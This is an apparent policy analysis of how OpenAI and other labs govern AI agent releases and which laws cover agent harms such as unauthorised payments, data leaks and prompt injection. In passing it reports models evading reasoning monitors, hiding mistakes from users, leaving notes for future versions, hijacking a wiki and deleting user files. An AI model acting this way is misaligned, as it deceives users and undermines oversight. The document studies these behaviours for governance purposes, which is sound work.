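OpenAI told the Journal that it hoped to keep the same base model and give it more reinforcement learning. Nearly two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. The pause in training had followed a separate incident that did not involve GPT-6.1 Astra.

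OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) contains formal findings for each tracked category. In the passages Zvi quotes, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry. It was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it had expanded its monitoring for misalignment, strengthened containment of models in training and designed its safeguards partly to prevent unauthorised actions during legitimate work.

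No comparable finding addressed whether the model now respected its users' limits well enough. Its alignment results were mostly close to GPT-6 Astra's, which suggests that more training corrected much of the problem with GPT-6.1. However, the results do not show which changes brought the new model up to the standard.

In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Zvi expects such monitoring to lose its value soon in the cases where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts. OpenAI was relying more on monitoring as its model became harder to monitor in at least some settings. That risk may have been reasonable, but customers have no published standard for judging it.

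### Reports of misaligned behaviour

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. Any employee can flag a possible incident, and safety and alignment teams then investigate it and decide whether to make it public (Reuters, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, The Business Times).

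OpenAI released six reports at the same time, describing models that had hidden mistakes from users, uploaded files to the internet so they could cite them, left instructions for future versions of themselves, and used websites to exchange information. An agent working for a customer could do any of the first three, so the reports can be useful to people who buy agent products. OpenAI warned that the reports did not show how often such behaviour occurred or the full range of its severity.

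The procedure followed a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. This reason is defensible, but nobody outside OpenAI could question it until a journalist found the wiki.

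The new procedure makes such silence less likely, since OpenAI now has criteria to apply, but it still leaves the choice to OpenAI's own teams. It also works after an incident has happened. A report might lead to a repair or influence the next launch, but the published account gives no number of reports that would be a reason to withdraw a product. The procedure suits overreach better than prompt injection, because an agent that obeys a fraudulent email may be badly defended without being misaligned.

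### Safety cases for training

In late September, OpenAI set out guidelines for the written safety case a developer should complete before a large run of reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, and the term comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described safety cases of the quality expected in those industries as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

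The guidelines have stricter rules than the Preparedness Framework about who may refuse a run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each case, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run should also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

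Under this arrangement the head of safety alone could stop a model from being trained, whereas under the Preparedness Framework even the full Safety Advisory Group can't stop one from going on sale. Zvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power did not rest with one level of management. He wants a model's attempt at forbidden behaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it.

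The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning and exclude both internal and external deployment. No one has to write a safety case before giving a model access to a customer's credit card. The guidelines could still benefit customers, but only indirectly, by improving the agents they eventually use. OpenAI recommends that training should penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks and should not reward cheating. A model that learns to respect restrictions in training may be less inclined to get around a customer's spending limit.

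### The staged review

Of these practices, the one OpenAI described on 18 November affects customers most directly. It requires one safety review before internal use and another before public release. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave. Once a model has wider access, its own alignment and the product's built-in controls become more important. The final stage includes Codex, the coding agent that customers run on their own computers.

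Some of the measures in the same account apply only to research. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research system so that staff can find the system's weaknesses. It has also built a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports. On 20 September, OpenAI had taken about two and a half hours to stop a training run after an alert, according to Mint. A customer whose agent is emptying a mailbox has to rely on the product's own controls instead.

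OpenAI says it monitors most internal and external settings, including every internal setting in which a model uses tools. Between this monitoring and the final safety review, a customer's agent now goes through a procedure that could cover prompt injection, leaks and overreach, whether or not the model has reached a capability threshold.

How much this procedure binds OpenAI depends on whether anyone has to review its determinations. They "may be reviewed" by the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the wording doesn't require a review. There could be a good reason for that, since reviewing a minor update to a harmless product would waste the group's time. A firmer rule could require review of specific decisions, such as any launch that gives an agent access to payment accounts.

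OpenAI has also not clearly committed to repeating the review each time it changes a released agent's access. The three stages describe the progress of a model, but ChatGPT Work was already public in August when OpenAI expanded its access by letting it act on signed-in websites. OpenAI says it judges its protections against a model's capabilities and access, which suggests that such a change should matter.

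### Outside assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

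These assessors have some influence over a launch because they can publish criticism, but there is no sign that they can block one. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi quotes the terms of Apollo's four-month assessment. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

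Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

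Even with full access, the first assessments would leave customers' agents mostly unexamined, because they concentrate on training and internal use. Transluce's work could help if it improves the tests OpenAI runs before a release. None of the four has the specific task of checking whether a finished product will pay a fraudulent invoice.

### How Anthropic and Google decide

Anthropic faced a smaller version of the GPT-6.1 decision when Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor in a coding test. Both companies had evidence that a new model was worse than the old one at something that affects ordinary users. Anthropic released its model, while GPT-6.1 was cancelled. Each company gave a plausible reason, but neither had published a limit that would have settled whether to release.

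Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy permits a pause over prompt injection but does not require one. The company's disclosure helps outsiders more than the policy does, because they can at least see what the company knew when it released Opus 4.8.

Google's general safety practices would govern whether Google DeepMind releases an agent that leaks addresses, and the framework gives outsiders no way to check how Google makes that decision. Google could well apply a strict internal standard, but its decisions are harder to judge from outside than Anthropic's because it publishes fewer figures on prompt injection.

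### Speed and visibility

Product teams have good reasons to keep these decisions informal. When someone finds a new way to hijack a browser agent, users need a fix within hours or days, and writing a report for a committee first would leave them exposed for longer. Many product changes, such as a new delivery screen in a grocery agent, are also too small to justify a Safeguards Report.

Informal decisions can also address problems that no test was designed to find. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. When a limited number of employees used it, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. A procedure based only on preset thresholds might have allowed access to continue.

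OpenAI has been slower to update its formal Preparedness Framework. It was already rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. While that work continued, the company introduced its misalignment reports, safety-case guidelines and staged review within about two months.

The need for speed is mainly a reason to let teams add protections without waiting for review. A rule can let a team block an attack immediately and still require a review before the team removes a safeguard or gives the agent more power. OpenAI's framework already gives the Safety Advisory Group a fast track for risks that develop suddenly, and it lets the company's leadership act without waiting for the group.

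The case for leaving release decisions to a company's discretion is weakest when the company relaxes a safeguard. When OpenAI stopped requiring users to watch its agents on email and banking sites, it did not have to show anyone outside the company that newer defences justified the change. There is no public record that anyone inside had to sign a document accepting the added risk.

The standard that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra could move in the same way. If OpenAI accepted slightly more deception in each new model because users liked its persistence, outsiders might see a worse score in one system card and a different test in the next, with no fixed number to compare them with. When GPT-6 Astra was released, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company must be "willing to slow down or withhold further scaling" when it lacks confidence in safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI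 begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The company's willingness to do so can change with its finances, its competitors or its chief scientist.

OpenAI can also rewrite its framework, which it says reflects its "evolving practices", and the same leadership that approves releases also approves amendments. But people can see when the framework changes. When OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025, it recorded the change in a change log and gave reasons that critics could dispute. By contrast, users had to compare old and new help pages to discover that ChatGPT's agents no longer needed supervision on sensitive sites.

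## What other rules cover, and proposals for the rest

Banking, privacy and product laws still apply to an agent that falls outside every frontier safety framework. Most of these laws can apply to small losses, unlike the frontier-model duties in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, which have severity thresholds similar to those in the frameworks. But some bind a bank or an employer rather than the agent's developer, and many apply only after harm has occurred.

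| Harm | Main rule | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted payment | US Regulation E | Banks and other providers of accounts or transfers | After the payment |
| Leaked personal data | EU General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations that handle the data | Before (security) and after (notification) |
| Exploited software flaw | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | After an attack, since 11 September 2026; also before release, from 11 December 2027 |
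| Injury, damaged property or destroyed personal files | EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, importers and some others | After the harm, for products released after 8 December 2026 |
| Broken promise to customers | US consumer-protection law | The business that made the promise | Mostly after the harm |

### Payments the user did not want

Regulation E limits how much a US bank customer can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, such as debit card payments. According to eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a customer who reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of discovering the loss loses at most $50. A customer who reports it later usually loses at most $500. If a customer leaves a suspicious payment on a statement unreported for 60 days, they can be liable for the full amount of later transfers that a prompt report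 would have prevented.

A customer who promptly reports a $1,000 theft made with stolen card details loses $50, but a customer who authorised a $1,000 payment loses all of it. An agent's payments may count as authorised because the user gave the agent access.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave the card or code, until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer make them. The official comment gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given, in which case the customer is "fully liable".

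A user who gives an agent a bank login resembles a parent who lends a card to a teenager, except that the rule defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A court could treat the agent as the user's tool, in which case the user made the payment, or treat the developer as the person who received access. The user would probably bear the loss either way. *AI in banking*, a blog post by Backbase, which sells banking software, calls the question unresolved.

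The user has a better case after a prompt injection. If planted text makes the agent reveal a card number and a thief uses it, the user never gave the thief access, and the official comments treat a transfer as unauthorised when someone obtained the card or code by fraud. But if the text makes the agent send the money itself, the thief never has the card number, and the bank could argue that the payment came from a tool the user had authorised. Whether the user bears the loss could depend on how the attack worked, which she can't see.

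Regulation E would not cover Geoffrey Fowler's egg purchase, for simpler reasons. The rule covers checking, savings and similar accounts, but Operator had access to his saved credit cards, which have separate protections. He also received the eggs, which a bank could call a benefit.

The duties apply to "financial institutions". According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, these include any company that holds a consumer's account, or that issues a means of access to one and agrees to provide transfers. A developer whose agent uses an existing card at a shop's checkout does neither, but a developer that gave its agent a wallet for the customer's money might do both, and would then have a bank's duties under the rule.

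Regulation E does not require anyone to test an agent before it can make payments. The rule may still prevent some losses, because a bank that has to refund fraud has a reason to block suspicious transfers.

### Leaked personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, can apply to a leak of one person's address. Article 32 requires organisations to protect personal data in proportion to the risk and to test their protections regularly. These duties apply before anything goes wrong, but they don't set a maximum failure rate for an agent.

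After a breach, Article 33 of the GDPR gives the responsible organisation 72 hours from becoming aware of it to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the organisation to tell the people affected.

The organisation responsible under the GDPR is often the developer's customer. Suppose a company connects an agent to its personnel mailbox and an attacker obtains an employee's address, as in Radware's ShadowLeak demonstration. The company would normally be the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the developer a "processor", which handles it on the company's behalf. The developer would have to report the breach to the company, which would have to report it to the regulator. With a consumer's private mailbox, the developer is more likely to be the controller, because the GDPR exempts people's purely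 personal activities.

The 72 hours begin only once the organisation knows about the breach. ShadowLeak showed nothing on the victim's screen, so a real attack of that kind might never have been reported. It is also debatable whether accidental sharing, such as an agent typing a user's phone number into an honest shop's form, counts as a breach of security.

### Security flaws and the Cyber Resilience Act

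The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has much shorter deadlines for software makers. When a manufacturer learns that an attacker has exploited a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, for which the final report is due a month after the fuller notice.

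These reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) notes that the duties cover products already on the market.

The threshold for a "severe" incident is lower than in the frameworks. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions. The Act sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage, so an attack on a few mailboxes could qualify.

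The Act defines a vulnerability to include a "susceptibility" that an attacker can exploit, which fits prompt injection well. But manufacturers must report a vulnerability only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. Demonstrations by researchers, such as ShadowLeak and EchoLeak, would probably not meet that test, though companies may report such flaws and near misses voluntarily. An attack like the one on Cline, in which someone published an unauthorised version of the coding tool, is much closer to what the Act requires companies to report.

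Many cloud agents may be outside the Act. The European Commission published non-binding guidance on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Act covers a product if users receive the software and can operate it on their side, but it usually doesn't cover software that runs remotely. A coding agent installed on a laptop would therefore be covered, but an agent used through a website probably would not.

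The Act can cover a cloud service that supports an installed app, because the European Union's definition of a product includes remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs for one of its functions. The same planted email could therefore lead to a mandatory report if it hijacked an agent through a phone app, but not through a website. Larger cloud providers have security duties under a separate EU directive.

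Most of the Act's other requirements take effect on 11 December 2027 and could affect whether a developer may release an agent. Orrick explains that a manufacturer must judge its product's risks against the level of security the law requires, not its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available safeguards are insufficient, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

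This rule comes closest of these to a condition for releasing an agent that is vulnerable to prompt injection. It will be hard to apply because nobody has a complete defence. A regulator might reasonably require a payment limit or narrower access instead of a model that never follows a planted instruction.

The guidance also addresses two weaknesses in current practice. Manufacturers have to review their security tests as new threats appear, not just repeat them. An update that changes a product's purpose or significantly alters its risk can require a new assessment. An update that lets an installed agent act on signed-in websites, an ability ChatGPT Work gained in August 2026, might qualify.

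The Act does much less about errors and overreach. An agent that deletes files by mistake might cause a reportable incident, because the Act protects data integrity. But an agent that buys unwanted eggs has no obvious security flaw.

### Compensation for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrects the date from 9 December in the original text.

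Under the EU's new rules, victims must show that the product was defective and caused harm, but they do not have to prove negligence, as the lawyer Barry Scannell explains in *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* (Bloomberg Law).

However, the Directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used professionally. Under its recitals, purely financial losses and privacy infringements do not create liability by themselves, so an unwanted purchase or a leaked address does not qualify.

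Users who lose files have a better chance of compensation. If the Directive had applied in 2025, Anurag Gupta might have had a claim for any personal files that Google's Gemini CLI deleted. Jason Lemkin could not have claimed for the business database that Replit's agent deleted.

For the harms it covers, the Directive gives victims of prompt injection several advantages:

- The manufacturer's liability does not fall because a third party, such as the attacker, also contributed to the damage.
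- The manufacturer can avoid liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but developers have known about prompt injection for years.
- Terms of service cannot exclude the liability.

A court may reduce the compensation if the victim was also at fault. A developer could argue that a user should have read the confirmation request before clicking "yes", and the user could reply that the product had trained her to click "yes" without reading.

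A victim with a plausible claim can also ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence, which could include unpublished attack rates. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. Evidence that a product did not meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements could therefore help a victim win compensation.

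### Consumer-protection cases

The US Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer advertises that its agent always asks before buying, and the agent often does not, a regulator could treat the advertisement as deceptive. Such enforcement could protect people like Fowler, whose loss was too small to justify a lawsuit. But it also gives developers a reason to make vaguer promises, which are harder to break.

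California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, concerns the actions of agents, mostly what OpenAI's models allegedly did to outside organisations during training and testing. The state describes the company as a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the community. A ruling for California could make a developer liable for harm to people who never bought its product, whom the payment rules don't protect.

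### Voluntary standards and shared responsibility

CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards institute NIST, is developing voluntary guidelines on agent security. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), replying to CAISI's request for information, called prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness". The Forum asked for repeatable ways to measure reliability and resistance to injection, and for tests in highly realistic working environments. It also asked for guidance on giving agents access to tools.

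The Frontier Model Forum also warned about unsafe configuration. If an agent has weak login controls, or its owner extends it beyond its intended use, a small manipulation can become a wider breach. Testing the model before release can't detect these mistakes, because the customer makes them afterwards.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and access before deploying it, choose the points at which a person must approve an action, and test the agent. It also covers what users need to know to use the agent responsibly. This is sensible advice for companies that deploy agents, but it is voluntary and does not set a failure rate that would prevent a release.

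In its June 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a responsibility shared among five groups:

| Group | Part of the work |
|---|---|
| Developers | Anticipate how people will use their models, and work on defences against injection and memory poisoning |
| Deployers, who offer the agent to users | Isolate the agent, restrict its access and watch for unusual behaviour |
| Makers of tools and supporting software | Supply the components that developers and deployers build into agents |
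| Third parties, such as shops | May be able to detect what an agent has authority to do |
| Users | Choose the tasks and the permissions |

OpenAI, Instacart and Fowler could each have prevented the egg purchase. OpenAI, which both developed and deployed Operator, could have made it ask before every purchase. Instacart might have recognised that an agent was placing the order and requested approval. Fowler could have removed his saved card first. The Forum's brief does not oblige any of them to take these steps.

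The Forum's account spreads responsibility beyond developers, which benefits its members, but it is largely accurate because a developer can't know what access a customer will grant next year. The Forum adds that security guidance should match the parts of the system each group controls. By that standard, OpenAI was mostly responsible for the egg purchase, since Fowler could not change how Operator asked for confirmation.

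Under the Product Liability Directive, if several companies are liable for the same damage, a victim can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies can settle their shares afterwards. This makes claiming compensation much easier for a user whose agent combines a model, a browser and a connector from different makers.

The Forum's brief and CAISI's planned guidelines, like Singapore's framework, cannot stop a developer from releasing an agent. They could matter more if a law or a large customer's contract required developers to follow them.

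### A new tracked category and the dilution argument

A developer could add agent reliability to its frontier framework, with a maximum failure rate in place of a capability threshold. This option seems logical, but nobody appears to have formally proposed it. Andrew Maynard criticized OpenAI for moving persuasion out of its framework and into work with no published thresholds. His criticism lends some support to the option, but he was not writing about purchases or leaks.

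The best objection to an agent category is that ordinary harms would take attention away from catastrophic ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both gave similar reasons for keeping their main thresholds high. Their reasoning applies to an agent category too, though neither company was rejecting a specific proposal for one.

The objection can be a strong one, because even a tiny reduction in a very large risk can be worth more than preventing many small losses. Suppose a week of extra work by a review group would reduce the chance of a $200 billion disaster by one in a million. The expected saving would be $200,000, as much as the highest estimate of the loss from the Grok wallet. If the reduction were one in 10,000, the expected saving would be $20 million. These probabilities are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones well.

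A committee responsible for both ordinary harms and rare disasters could also drift towards the ordinary harms, because they are easier to see and fix. Customers complain about wrong purchases every week, and a team can watch the success rate of prompt injections fall from 4% to 0.2%. Work to prevent a rare disaster, such as a biological attack, gives no such feedback.

Adding limits on hazards such as mistaken purchases might weaken a framework's authority. Reaching a threshold is now rare and requires a serious response. If every new agent exceeded such a limit, executives would get used to approving exceptions. They might then be more willing to approve one for a model with dangerous cyber capabilities.

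These are good reasons not to give OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group another category, but weaker reasons to have no limits at all, because a different group could enforce limits. Google DeepMind's lower capability levels and OpenAI's second framework show that developers can work with more than one level of harm. It is too early to know whether the lower levels have taken attention away from the higher ones.

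Some small failures may also provide warning of large ones. In both the egg order and the Hugging Face break-in, an agent exceeded its authority to reach a goal, though the stakes were very different. A developer that counted minor cases of overreach might notice a dangerous tendency sooner, which is a good reason to track them. The same argument doesn't apply to ordinary mistakes, such as ordering the wrong printer cartridge, because they reveal little about catastrophic risk.

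### A separate product framework with pass marks

A separate framework would avoid most of the dilution problem. A product safety group could publish limits for prompt injection, leaks and unauthorised actions, and a named executive would have to sign a public explanation before releasing an agent that exceeded any of them. This option, too, is mainly hypothetical. VentureBeat comes closest to arguing for it, but it advises buyers to set their own pass marks.

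One limit could not suit every agent. Suppose a developer is willing to accept expected losses of $100,000 for every million hostile pages its agents read. If a successful attack costs $10 on average, up to 1% of attacks may succeed:

1,000,000 × 1% × $10 = $100,000

If a successful attack costs $1,000, the limit falls to 0.01%. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of 0.21% on OpenAI's own injection test would be within the first limit but 21 times the second. The developer could wait for a much better model or cap the agent's payments at $10. A pass mark based on expected losses would therefore give developers a reason to set spending limits as well as improve training.

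Critics could object that a published limit encourages developers to choose an easy test. A 1% limit on Anthropic's old browser test, for example, would have been nearly useless, because Claude Opus 4.8 could pass that test and still do badly on its harder replacement.

An outside body could reduce this problem by choosing the attacks and replacing them regularly. Developers could also compare each new model with its predecessor on the same test, and publish a reason if they release a model that does worse. Anthropic did this voluntarily when Opus 4.8 did worse on the coding test, which suggests that the rule would not be very burdensome. Executives could still stop a model that passed if it had a fault that no test had measured.

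### Comparable figures and outside audits

The Frontier Model Forum supports part of the case for common disclosure of attack rates. In its letter to CAISI, it asks for repeatable evaluations, and in a brief it adds that the industry needs standard tests of reliability on sensitive tasks even when there is no attacker. But the letter does not request a duty to publish the results.

Developers may resist publishing test results because rigorous testing produces worse numbers and because the details may help attackers. A common test would largely solve the first problem because every company would face the same attacks. Testers could address the second by publishing how often attacks succeed but not the attacks themselves. Gray Swan's public tracker already does something similar for prompt injection.

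Developers could train their models to pass a common test, so the testers would have to keep some attacks secret and add new ones. That would make results from different years harder to compare, but buyers could still compare products tested in the same month.

Outside audits have stronger support, but mostly for catastrophic risks, as in the commentary on Google DeepMind's framework. OpenAI's four outside assessors are also not responsible for approving finished agents.

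The Cyber Resilience Act could introduce some outside checks. It applies stricter assessment procedures to products it lists as "important", including web browsers. Orrick explains that a product's core function determines whether it belongs on the list. An AI browser that people install would therefore probably qualify, while an agent that only sorts email might not. Manufacturers of some listed products can still assess themselves if they follow an official standard that covers the core function.

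An audit can quickly become outdated because agents may change every week. Good auditors are also scarce, and they may be reluctant to criticise developers who pay them. A practical compromise would be to audit an agent before it first gains access to money, health records or other people's data, and again when that access expands. In 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT agent and found an attack that a test of the model alone would have missed, which shows why such audits might be worth the cost.

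### Reports of ordinary incidents

The European Union has already adopted rules for reporting less-than-catastrophic security problems in products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act. Zvi would also count attempts that a safeguard blocks, at least during training. A broader system could include unauthorised payments and accidental deletions, and apply to agents that run only in the cloud. No published proposal appears to combine all of these.

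Such a system could produce thousands of reports about trivial mistakes. It could also penalise careful developers, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents. To limit the paperwork, companies could report serious cases individually and give only quarterly totals for the rest. Publishing the number of tasks alongside the number of failures would make comparisons fairer, though a company with poor monitoring would still look better than it should.

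Under the European Union's Act, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase a company's liability, which removes one reason not to report. Small companies also avoid fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. But the detailed reports go mainly to the authorities, not to the public. ENISA must report on trends every two years, with the first report due by September 2028. Customers may therefore learn about general patterns without finding out how often a particular agent failed.

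### No change

No critic or company discussed here explicitly argues for leaving everything as it is. OpenAI comes closest by relying on its wider "safety stack" for harms below its framework's threshold.

There is a reasonable case for waiting. The best models have become much more resistant to prompt injection, known financial losses remain small, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra although no published rule appears to have required it. The new EU rules have had little time to work. A detailed law written in July 2025 might have focused on Watch Mode and other features of ChatGPT agent, a product that disappeared within about a year.

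The objection to waiting is that users bear much of the harm in the meantime. Regulation E may leave them with the loss when an agent exceeds its authority, and the EU's liability rules exclude purely financial harm. Developers can also remove a voluntary safeguard without explaining why. Even someone who opposes new limits, because they expect customers to abandon companies whose agents lose their money, has a good reason to support common disclosure. Customers can only respond that way if they can tell which agents are safer.
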